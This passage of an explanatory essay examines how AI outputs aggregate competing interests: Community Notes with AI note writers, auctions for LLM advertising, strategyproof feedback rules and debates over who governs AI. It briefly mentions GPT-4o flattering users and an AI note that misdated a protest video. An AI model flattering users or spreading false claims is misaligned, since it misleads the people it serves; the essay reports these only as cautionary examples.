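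The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If AI writers produced 52% of them in September 2026, as the Community Writer alone did in June, then people were producing about 11% fewer of the notes shown per day than before AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues argue that AI and human writers complement each other, because 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes. They take this to mean that people saw no need to add their own. Some of those posts might not have had a human note anyway, and on others the AI note may have discouraged someone from writing one.

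### Accuracy, delay and coordinated rating

Good ratings don't prove that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but the study predates AI writers. Li and Bakker's raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language, but the raters may not have checked every source.

Notes can also do harm before anyone approves them. In October 2025 a proposed note wrongly claimed that a video of large protest crowds in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

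The opposite error is more common. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that between January 2021 and January 2025, X showed only 8.3% of all notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who would see the post had probably seen it. AI writers have sped up the writing of notes. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Even so, half of the posts on its longest list were more than three hours old when they were added, and raters still needed time to respond.

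Truong and colleagues tested the scoring software on simulated raters, so they knew in advance which notes were truly helpful. The software hid about 1% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% when each note had a realistic number of ratings, even though all the raters were honest. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from missing ratings.

The software was also vulnerable to dishonest raters, who could suppress the helpful notes they targeted if they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters. X filters out people who often disagree with the final verdicts, but in the simulation this stopped working once about 12% of raters were consistently dishonest, because their ratings had begun to change the verdicts. These results come from simulations, and X has other defences, including limits on accounts that seem to be coordinating. Still, the results show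 that requiring both sides to agree gives a determined minority a veto.

Approval can also be temporary. The software recalculates as new ratings arrive, so even an accurate note can disappear after X has shown it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

### What the company controls

X says its staff can't edit notes, and it publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check whether it applied the formula correctly. They can suggest changes to the code, but X decides which to accept. X also changes the formula itself. In November 2025, it announced a trial of a new scoring method after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

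Changing the threshold can change which notes pass, even if all the ratings stay the same. If A, B, C and D are notes, B and C pass at the current threshold of 0.4. Only C would pass at 0.5, and none would pass at 0.75.

X also decides who may rate, which tests AI writers must pass, how many notes they can submit and which posts they can see. Its parent company competes under these rules with the Community Writer, which faces the same tests and quotas as other AI writers. SpaceXAI has published the writer's code. But X forbids developers from using its content to train frontier models, while SpaceXAI has further trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data, so an outside developer may be unable to build an equivalent writer.

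In February 2026 X also began a trial in which an AI system drafts a note when a volunteer requests one. Other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, but the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. People still decide whether X shows the note, but they have less control over its content.

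Finally, X can end the programme or replace it, as Meta did in 2025 when it replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. Volunteers could respond to an unwelcome change by refusing to rate, since X can't show new notes under the current formula without their ratings. But a boycott would also leave misleading posts without notes, and X could get around it by changing the formula.

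## Auctions and other rules meant to make reports honest

Community Notes works only if enough raters are honest, and a gate gives the developer a reason to overstate its objections. Economists often deal with such problems by charging for influence. Several research groups have designed auctions for AI outputs, mainly for advertisers, and others have looked for rules that reward honesty without payments.

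### What exaggeration gains

In the four-output example, adding up honest rewards picks C, which gives each party 0.9. If the community multiplies its rewards by 10, the totals become 1 for A, 4 for B, 9.9 for C and 10 for D, so D wins. The community gains 0.1 and the developer loses 0.9. Any factor above 9 makes D win, and the developer can make B win by multiplying its own rewards by more than 6. If both exaggerate by the same factor, C wins again, so each party has a reason to exaggerate more than the other.

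Drawing lots for each selection limits how much a party can gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example, X is worth 2 to the developer, Y is worth 2 to the community, and the parties have equal chances of selecting. Each output gets a 50% share if both parties report honestly. If the developer exaggerates without limit, X's share rises to 58%, according to an independent calculation, because X gets all of the developer's selections and, through leakage, about 16% of the community's.

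(Falahati and colleagues' proof that honesty pays in the curation game covers neither case, since it relies on the developer's preferences taking priority.)

### Paying for the harm to others

The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. It treats rewards as amounts of money and has three steps:

1. Each party reports what every output is worth to it.
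2. The mechanism picks the output with the highest total.
3. Each party pays what its presence costs the others.

If both parties are honest, C wins. Without the developer, the community would have chosen D and received 1 instead of 0.9, so the developer pays 0.1. Without the community, the developer would have received 1 instead of 0.9, so the community also pays 0.1.

| Reports | Winner | Developer's reward minus payment | Community's reward minus payment |
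|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | C | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Community multiplies its rewards by 10 | D | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Developer claims C is worth 0 to it | B | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |

Each lie still changes the winning output, but the payment takes away more than the liar gains. After paying, the community has its own reward, plus the developer's reported reward from the winning output, minus the most the developer could have had alone. The community can't change that last amount, so it does best when the winning output has the highest total of the community's true reward and the developer's reported reward. If the community reports honestly, the mechanism picks that output.

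When the parties compete for a single item, VCG becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. That bid is what the item was worth to the runner-up, who would have won it if the winner had not taken part.

### Bidding for each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which advertisers bid to influence these probabilities. Each advertiser supplies its own language model and a single bid. The auction averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model in proportion to its advertiser's bid.

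Suppose an airline's model always continues a sentence with "fly" and a resort's model always continues it with "stay". If the airline bids 2 and the resort bids 1, the next word has a 67% chance of being "fly". If "fly" appears, the airline pays the lowest amount it could have bid and still produced "fly" with the same random draw. It pays nothing if "stay" appears.

Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers probabilities that are closer to its own model's for every token, without overshooting, and not that it can put a value on every possible text. Under their averaging rule, a higher bid never moves the probabilities away from what the advertiser wants, and the advertiser pays more only when it gets a better result. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't have this property. In their example, two advertisers with equal bids both want a token to appear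 50% of the time, but it appears 56%.

They demonstrated the auction on a customised version of Google's Bard, using the made-up brands Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. As the airline's share of the bids fell from 100% to zero, the text changed from an ad for the airline to a joint ad and then to an ad for the resort. Competing brands were harder to combine. When Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel bid nearly equal amounts, the averaging rule produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. The demonstration shows how bids change the text, but it doesn't test the auction against advertisers who try to cheat.

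The auction also assumes that advertisers supply honest models. A simple case suggests that an advertiser could gain by misreporting its model's probabilities, though Dütting and colleagues consider this implausible. Suppose the airline wants "fly" 60% of the time, while the resort bids 1 and always wants "stay". By an independent calculation, an honest airline would have to bid 5 to raise "fly" to 50%, and would pay 0.58 per word on average. If it submitted a model that always outputs "fly", it could bid 1 for the same 50% and pay an average of 0.19 per word.

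Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) make the same objection in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. They add that an advertiser could pay for most of a sentence and then lose the bid for the token that contains its name, and that the advertiser's costs grow with the length of the text. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that expressing a preference for every token requires much more communication than bidding on a finished text.

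### Bidding for whole replies

Soumalias and colleagues propose an auction called MOSAIC, which works with complete replies. A model first writes several candidates, with instructions to try to mention the advertisers. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate, and the auction picks one at random. As the number of candidates grows, each reply's probability becomes proportional to

reference model's probability × e^(total reward / τ)

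The reference model is the one the platform would use without advertising. The platform chooses τ, and a lower τ gives advertisers more influence. The formula is the same as for standard chatbot training, with advertisers' rewards in place of raters' and 1/τ as the strength of optimisation.

VCG works poorly here because it requires finding the exact best outcome, which is impractical when a model can write so many replies. If the platform uses an approximate search, an advertiser might gain by misreporting to steer the search. Soumalias and colleagues use a payment formula that makes honest reporting the best strategy with any set of candidate replies, however small.

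Suppose the reference model mentions an airline in 10% of its replies, and each mention is worth 2 to the airline. If τ is 1 and the airline is honest, mentions rise to 45%. The airline pays 0.41 on average and keeps a gain of 0.49. If it claims a mention is worth 4, mentions rise to 86%, but its payment rises to 1.58 and its gain falls to 0.13. Advertisers pay for how much they change the model's behaviour. An independent calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the average payment always equals τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) between the replies with and without the advertiser's report.

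The test used 1,250 runs, with 50 questions and two invented advertisers for each. With 20 candidates, the auction's replies scored almost as high as the researchers' estimate of the ideal result. This took about as much computing as five ordinary queries. The advertisers were copies of Llama 2, an open model, instructed to advertise, so the experiment didn't test how real companies bid or how people react. An auction can make advertisers honest about their preferences and still produce false claims about their products. One printed reply advertised a shop's apps and games, although the shop's description mentioned only musical instruments and learning aids.

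Users don't report anything in this auction. Their interests count only through the reference model, and the platform decides how much weight that model gets. For the same honest airline, independent calculations give these results:

| τ | Replies that mention the airline | Airline's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.79 |

The platform's revenue from this airline is highest when τ is about 0.45, and 90% of replies then mention the airline. Users who dislike the mentions might leave, which would give the platform a reason to choose a higher τ, but the auction doesn't account for this.

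### Ads outside the answer

OpenAI's stated policy for ChatGPT is to keep ads separate from the answers. In the four-output example, this policy would rule out A and B, in which the sponsor changes the recommendation. The developer would then choose C over D, and both parties would get 0.9. The policy is a gate that protects users, although the developer sets it.

Separation also makes the auction simpler. An advertiser competing for one space next to an answer only has to report what that space is worth to it, without supplying a language model or scoring whole replies. A second-price auction is enough to make its bid honest.

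The conflict remains because the company that sells the ads also trains the model. The company could favour sponsors through the model's standing instructions, as in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. Outsiders could compare answers with and without ads to check whether the ads changed them. That comparison would miss any commercial influence on training, since the same model would write both sets of answers.

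### Paying for a shared model

An auction for each reply suits advertisers, who want different things from different conversations. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-time payment for influence over the model itself. A provider trains one model for several groups that can't each afford their own, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its rewards and its number of members. The provider then trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model.

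A fixed scale for all reports limits exaggeration. If, for example, no reward can be negative and the highest is always 1, a group can't multiply all its rewards by 10. It can still understate the value of outputs it likes less, and Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, this benefits the group under most conditions.

For example, suppose the developer and the community in the four-output example are two such groups of equal size. All four outputs start out equally likely, and the strength of optimisation is 5. By an independent calculation, honest reports lead the model to produce C 89% of the time and B 7% of the time, which gives the community a reward of 0.84. If the community claims that B is worth nothing to it, the model produces C 95% of the time and the community's reward rises to 0.88.

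Sun and colleagues extend VCG payments to this kind of training. In the example, a group would pay for the loss it causes to the other group's net reward, meaning that group's reward minus the training penalty. The community would pay 0.21 if it were honest and 0.25 if it lied about B, and this increase is slightly more than it would gain by lying. Sun and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when the provider measures rewards with some error. They report that experiments with real language models confirmed both the problem and the remedy.

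### When users have to pay

These mechanisms suit advertisers and hospitals better than they suit a developer and its users. Advertisers already pay for influence and have staff who decide what it is worth. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about flights has little reason to work out a bid that will almost never change the result.

Users could also defeat the payments by agreeing to exaggerate together, even though VCG stops a community that bids as one body from exaggerating. Suppose ten users each hold a tenth of the community's rewards. If all ten multiply their reports by 20, D beats C by 20 to 18.9. If any one of them were removed, D would still win by 18 to 17.1. No single user changes the outcome, so none of them pays anything, but together they leave the developer 0.9 worse off.

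If the developer both takes part and keeps the community's payment, it has a new reason to lie. If it claims that A is worth 1.79 to it, C still wins, by 1.8 to 1.79, but the community's payment rises from 0.1 to 0.89 because the developer now appears to be giving up much more. To avoid this, an independent body would have to run the mechanism and keep the payments.

Even honest bids favour the rich, because they measure willingness to pay. Suppose the travel company would pay ten times as much as its customers for each point of reward. Measured in money, B then beats C by 10.3 to 9.9. The company pays 0.7, and the customers pay nothing but get an output worth 0.3 to them. The customers lose C because they have less money, even though both parties bid honestly and the mechanism worked as intended.

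### Honesty without payments

If a rule can't use money, it can make exaggeration pointless by ignoring how strongly people claim to feel. Suppose three raters score a proposed change to a chatbot at 1, 2 and 6. The average is 3, and the third rater can raise it to 5 by claiming 12, but the median is 2 in both cases.

The median can also fail to reflect a large loss. If two people would gain 1 from the change and the third would lose 10, the median rater supports it, although the three would lose 8 in total. With only a developer and a community, the median also depends on who chooses the default.

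Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to human feedback. Their method estimates each rater's rewards from that rater's own choices, then takes the median of the estimates. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) describes the method as approximately strategyproof. That paper's own analysis assumes that the developer already knows everyone's reported preferences and examines which ways of combining them encourage honest reporting.

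### Impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model by the average effect of its choices, which they call its impact. They assume that each option has a list of features and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. For each choice between two options, the impact is

difference in features × (probability of picking the first option − ½)

and the model's overall impact is the average over all the choices it faces. Multiplying each feature's impact by the weight a person gives that feature, then adding up the results, gives that person's welfare. A welfare of zero is what they would get from a model that chose at random.

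Suppose the travel assistant makes two kinds of choice equally often: whether to recommend the cheaper flight or the sponsored one, and whether to include an ad or leave it out. The cheaper flight is worth 3 more to customers than the sponsored one, and 1 less to the company. Leaving out the ad is worth 1 more to customers than including it, and 2 less to the company. The table shows independent calculations for several rules.

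| Rule | Cheaper flight | No ad | Customers' welfare | Company's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, honest reports | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Highest total, company claims the cheaper flight costs it 4 | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0.75 |
| Random dictatorship with equal chances | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Customers decide on flights, company decides on ads | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two rules are examples of voting by issues. Such a rule makes each choice using only which option each party prefers, and a vote for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof and follows the parties' preferences when they all agree. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these rules because the paper allows only preferences that are weighted sums of features. In the example, this means a customer's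 preference about ads doesn't depend on which flight the assistant recommends.

Random dictatorship does badly here because it ignores that customers care more about flights and the company cares more about ads. Letting customers decide about flights and the company decide about ads achieves the highest total without giving either a reason to lie. But whoever divides the decisions has to know in advance who cares more about each one, and if they relied on the parties' reports, both would again have a reason to exaggerate.

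Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can give each person the same average welfare as they would get from a random dictatorship, because the model can also choose at random. A developer therefore wouldn't need to train a separate model for each person and draw lots among them. In the example, the single model picks each option half the time. If the lottery would always pick the same option in some choices, a single model may only be able to come arbitrarily close to the same welfare.

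They also show that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, and is strategyproof, if raters always pick the option they prefer and each rater has the same influence on every kind of choice. But if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, each can gain by exaggerating. In the travel example, honest customers would pick the reply without an ad 73% of the time, the company would pick it 12% of the time, and the trained model would leave out the ad in 43% of cases. If customers picked the ad-free reply every time, this would rise to 56%. This counts as exaggeration even though the customers would only be choosing what they prefer more consistently.

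### The cost in practice

In theory, a random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare, as in the travel example. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss in four existing datasets of human choices, with each person equally likely to be the dictator. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people who preferred each option.

| Choices about | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
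|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. The researchers call it limited compared with the theoretical worst case, but a quarter of the achievable welfare in chatbot responses would be a lot to give up for honest reports. The figure for accidents is also less reliable. The fitted preferences predicted only about 60% of new choices in a sample of that data, compared with 88% for kidneys, and errors in estimating preferences can look like disagreement between people.

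The participants had no particular reason to lie, so the data shows how much a rule meant to make reports honest might reduce welfare, but not how much lying it would prevent. In the first version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was "not a major issue for chatbots" at present and would matter more as AI systems made more consequential decisions. If they are right about chatbots, adopting a random dictatorship could reduce welfare more than exaggerated reports would.

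All of these people also counted as equals, and none of them was the developer. The lottery is strategyproof with any fixed weights, so it would still be strategyproof if the developer had a 99% chance of being the dictator.

Rules designed to make reports honest can also leave some people badly off. Among the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, some would have been worse off under the random dictatorship than with a model that chose at random. The same was true under RLHF and under the rule that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose setting a minimum welfare for each person and maximising the total subject to those minimums. In effect, this gives more weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. The method protected the people who had been worst off but lowered average welfare somewhat, mostly because of a small number of people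 whose minimums were hardest to meet.

However, a guaranteed minimum gives people a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose the travel company is guaranteed 0.4. If it reports honestly, the assistant always includes the ad and recommends the cheaper flight 70% of the time, and the company gets exactly 0.4. If the company claims that the cheaper flight costs it 2 instead of 1, the assistant recommends that flight only 60% of the time. The company then gets 0.45, and its customers' welfare falls from 0.05 to −0.1.

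## Who should have the last word

A guaranteed minimum, a lottery or a vote works only once somebody has chosen it and set its numbers. The developer, its users and the wider public can each claim the right to do so. Their claims may cover any of three powers:

1. choosing the outputs
2. choosing the aggregation rule
3. changing that rule later

On Community Notes, volunteers choose which notes appear, while X chose the scoring formula and can change it.

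Whoever can change the rule may be able to undo everyone else's choices. If the travel company and its customers agree on a gate that leads to C, the company can still get B if it can raise the minimum later. A promise to leave the rule alone for a year would at least give customers time to look for another assistant.

People can also choose a rule without noticing, because the loss function used in training is, as An and Du put it, an implicit aggregation rule.

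### The developer's claim

The developer is legally responsible for its model. People who blame GPT-4o for harming users have sued OpenAI, not the users who gave it a thumbs-up. It would be unfair to hold a company liable for outputs it had no power to stop, so liability supports a veto over outputs that could break the law. But liability doesn't help the company choose among lawful outputs, so if B and C are both legal, the travel company can't cite it as a reason to prefer B.

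Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. An essay published by Publix argues for more direct democratic control, against what it describes as a common belief that only big technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to win an AI race against non-democratic rivals. Technical knowledge helps predict what a rule will do but doesn't settle whether customers or advertisers should benefit. The two questions can be hard to separate in practice, since a rule's dangers depend on what the model can do. Experts could explain the consequences of each option and leave the choice to someone else.

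Some limits on an AI system should probably hold regardless of how people vote. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI may need built-in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices, even in a society where those practices have wide support. But this doesn't show that developers should set the constraints. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how people there use AI, and training a model seems to give developers no better claim to that right. He also warns that building AI around a single moral doctrine, even a true one, would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

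A developer can answer that nobody has to use its product. How much this protects users depends on what else they can get and how hard it is to switch. Suppose a rival assistant gives reply C, and customers stay with the travel company if its reply is worth at least 0.9 to them, minus whatever they lose by switching.

| Cost of switching | Replies that keep customers | Company's choice | Customers' reward |
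|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | C, D | C | 0.9 |
| 0.6 to just below 0.9 | B, C, D | B | 0.3 |
| 0.9 or more | A, B, C, D | A or B | 0 or 0.3 |

Customers who are free to leave can reject what the developer offers, and when switching is easy, this gets them C without a vote. But if every rival also gives B, leaving gains them nothing. Users who wanted GPT-4o couldn't get it from a competitor because OpenAI had not released the model's weights.

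Staying also doesn't prove consent. A customer who puts up with B because switching would cost 0.7 hasn't agreed that B is fair, and the company may have introduced B after the customer came to depend on the assistant.

### The users' claim

Users experience a model's effects and often know their own needs best. *To democratize or not to democratize AI* argues that local knowledge can make AI systems more effective and less harmful, although it urges care about who participates. This argument depends on local knowledge improving results, so it would weaken if a developer learned to predict what users needed.

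Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that people should help govern a system that shapes their actions, because otherwise those who run it dominate them. This argument doesn't depend on whether their participation leads to better results. It draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought a just society lets people help determine the conditions in which they act.

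Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) on an algorithm for dividing goods. Participants thought it was fairer when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't have this effect. People may value having a say for its own sake, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and found nothing better. A company could also exploit a feeling of fairness by consulting customers mainly to make them content with B. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require decision-makers to take people's views seriously as well as hear them.

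One objection is that the users who speak up may not be typical. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest selecting participants with the methods used for representative citizens' assemblies. Users could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. These methods reduce the bias towards the most committed users, but most people would influence the outcome only indirectly.

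Users may also approve of replies that harm them, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery. Asking them again later would help only if they had learned more by then, and a company that hid a cheaper flight from them has little reason to reveal it. This supports independent checks on the information users receive more than it supports taking the decision away from them.

### People who never use the system

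Users' choices can also harm people who have no say in them. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system affects, including small children and animals, who may need others to represent them. The underlying idea is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, which political theorists call the all-affected interests principle.

Suppose the cheaper flight leaves at night and wakes residents near the airport. The residents value A at 1, B at 0.8, because some customers who see both prices will take the cheaper flight, and C and D at 0. If their rewards count as much as the other parties', the totals are 2 for A, 2.1 for B, 1.8 for C and 1 for D. B wins, although C would win if the residents were not counted. Giving non-users a say can therefore hurt users and help the company, which then has a reason to exaggerate how much the residents suffer.

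C would still win if the residents' rewards counted for less than about 63% of the other parties'. Someone therefore has to decide how much each group counts, as well as who is affected. A popular chatbot may affect nearly everyone slightly and a few people severely. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and gives randomness a role in this. If customers had a claim three times as strong as the residents', a lottery could follow the customers' preference 75% of the time. This lottery should choose the replies themselves, because in the training loop described earlier, a party that makes a quarter of the selections can end up with none of the outputs.

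### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. He makes five objections.

He thinks the case for participation is weak because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy. Nobody expects a public vote on the recipe for a soft drink, and a travel assistant may not need one either. But Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle*, which Gabriel presented in Oxford in 2025, that AI systems must be justifiable to the people they affect. They think telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless isn't enough, and that its principles should come from a fair process. The demand for legitimacy probably grows with a system's power. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI in public roles must meet a standard of public justification,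 support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off.

Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. The airport example supports him, since an aviation authority may already restrict night flights, and the residents' interests would then count twice. But existing law leaves many choices open. For example, a ban on hiding cheaper fares would rule out A but wouldn't settle the choice between B and C.

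His third objection is that participation takes resources and so leads to injustice. Someone with two jobs has less time to take part than a lobbyist. Paying a small random sample of people to participate would reduce this problem, as would consulting them only on the most important decisions.

Himmelreich adds that participation is morally short-sighted and creates new problems. The public can overlook harms, but so can a company, as OpenAI did when it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Fixed limits and expert advice could correct some of the mistakes either one makes.

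Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate calls for it. This seems right for some of them, since voting on a chatbot's rules won't raise the pay of the people who label its training data. But if the injustice is that a few companies make decisions for everyone else, giving others a say addresses it directly.

None of this is a defence of control by developers. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more public participation. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

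Giving public authorities the last word also has risks. An agency too close to the airlines could require assistants to recommend sponsored flights first, which would leave only A and B. A government could ban replies that criticise it. Both abuses would be harder if authorities had to publish their reasons and their decisions could be appealed to independent courts. Gabriel's proposal to align AI with human rights would limit governments as well as companies, though he acknowledges that people disagree about which rights should count.

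Majorities can be oppressive too. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic* criticises a "homogenizing" kind of democracy, which looks for the majority's values and pushes minorities to go along with them. Gabriel's answer is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rules on a particular subject for different reasons. Such a consensus may be thin. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues (2019), which found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents.

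### The collective-control proposal

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, work out what public control of an AI system could involve. They describe the system as a social choice function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. In the example, a chatbot helps secondary school students find degree courses. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements. Eight educational institutions each want it to promote their own agenda.

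The students ask the questions but aren't among the ten stakeholders in the example, although the paper's general definition covers everyone affected. The institutions would also win any majority vote if they agreed with each other, such as a vote to leave out their drop-out rates. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some stakeholders may deserve more weight, but they leave open who the stakeholders are in a given case.

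The paper excludes the developer from the stakeholders because the developer already decides what f looks like. In the four-output example, if the customers are the only stakeholders, the paper's unanimity condition rules out C because they all prefer D, and the company gets nothing. But the condition compares only outputs that the system can produce, so a company that built an assistant that can't give C or D could still choose B and satisfy the condition.

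The paper also proposes ways to measure how well a system responds to stakeholders. Its participation condition requires that stating a preference never leaves a stakeholder worse off. Testers could run the system with and without each stakeholder's input and count how often the condition fails. For unanimity, the more practical of two suggested tests compares the system's normal output with its output without any stakeholder input. But a system that ignored everybody would pass both this test and the participation test, because its outputs would be the same either way, apart from random variation. Comparing its outputs with a range of alternatives could expose the problem, but testers would need to know which alternatives to try.

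Bachmann and colleagues propose that the public make collective decisions throughout development, not just about the finished system. This could also prevent a company from building an assistant that can't give C or D.

| Stage | What stakeholders would decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for a use | Which tests the system must pass, and the pass marks | Vote for a set of tests and take the median of the proposed pass marks |
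| Training data | How much of each type to include, and what to exclude | Combine people's preferred shares |
| Labels | How to treat disagreements among the people labelling data | Vote on a label or keep the range of answers |
| Model design | Trade-offs such as accuracy against energy use | Vote among workable designs or veto some |
| Alignment | Which principles to train on | Vote for a set of principles |
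| Everyday use | Which sources and principles the model should use | Decide in advance |

Under this proposal, the travel company would need permission before building its assistant. Stakeholders might require that at most 1% of replies hide a cheaper fare, and they would have a say in whether the finished assistant had met that standard. The company would need separate permission to use the same model for hotel bookings. A developer whose model runs a thousand products would need a thousand such decisions, which makes Himmelreich's objection about resources hard to dismiss.

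Bachmann and colleagues present a framework for analysis but don't design the institutions that would carry it out. A developer that refused to take part would keep its power unless a law, a contract or public pressure forced it to comply.

### The regress of choosing a rule

Even a willing developer would need to know how much weight each stakeholder should have. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle this democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. But the council also needs a voting rule, and somebody has to choose its members. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution for an AI model only moves the question "one level up", because the constitution also comes from combining people's preferences.

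The four-output example shows why another vote, this time on which rule to use, may not help. Suppose the possible rules are "the company decides", "add the rewards" and "customers decide", which lead to B, C and D respectively. (The company breaks its tie between A and B in the customers' favour.) The company would choose "the company decides", and customers would choose "customers decide". The total rewards to both parties under the three rules are 1.3, 1.8 and 1, so adding the rewards selects "add the rewards". Each rule selects itself, so the parties are no closer to agreement.

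Gabriel discusses a way to choose principles without a vote. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. People behind the veil wouldn't know whether they owned shares in the company, so they couldn't favour it for that reason.

The veil removes this bias, but people behind it could still disagree. If they wanted the highest expected reward and the table's units were comparable, they would choose C when their chance of turning out to be on the company's side was between 10% and about 86%. If that chance matched the company's share of the people involved, it would probably be far below 10%, and they would choose D. People who wanted to protect whoever ended up worst off would choose C whatever the chance. So people behind the veil would have to agree on how to treat risk and whom to count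 before they could settle on an option.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI fail to make morally controversial outputs legitimate when people reasonably disagree. A perfect procedure may not exist. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that designing such procedures is an art. In practice, the regress over who decides can stop at a procedure that people accept enough to follow even when they lose.

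### Where the regress could stop

Law is the most familiar final authority. Courts and legislatures already have procedures for settling disputes, and a law can bind a developer that never agreed to it. But national laws fit a global technology poorly, and legislators can't decide every default setting. They could set the outer limits and require companies to announce rule changes in advance.

A charter could cover more detail. The developer would publish its aggregation rule and a procedure for changing it, such as requiring the consent of both the company and its users. If the rule currently produces C, both sides are protected, because the company would veto a move to D and the customers would veto a move to B. But if it produces B, the company can veto a move to C, which would leave it 0.1 worse off and customers 0.6 better off. So the charter would protect a bad starting rule as firmly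 as a good one. It would also need outside enforcement, or the company could rewrite it.

An independent body could review the rule and correct any flaws it started with. Choosing the body's members by lottery and giving them fixed terms would make it harder for the company to fill it with allies. The company might still influence the body by controlling its funding and information. A body that depended on the travel company for all its data, for example, might never learn how often the assistant hid cheaper fares. The body would therefore need its own budget and the right to inspect the system.

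Personalisation, such as ChatGPT's settings for tone, avoids some collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up so that everyone can eat where they like. People could also be grouped by country or by similarities in their feedback, with a separate AI system for each group. But this could divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals might conflict. Some decisions also can't be split, as when a government needs one system for all its citizens.

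Personalisation also works better for disagreements among users than for those between users and the developer. If every customer prefers D and can choose it, the travel company gets nothing, so it would want to limit their choices. A minimum of 0.5 would lead them to C. Someone must still set that limit and decide who can change it, but the parties no longer need to agree on matters such as tone. Where a choice affects outsiders, as with the night flight, a personal setting doesn't protect them, so the limits would have to account for their interests.
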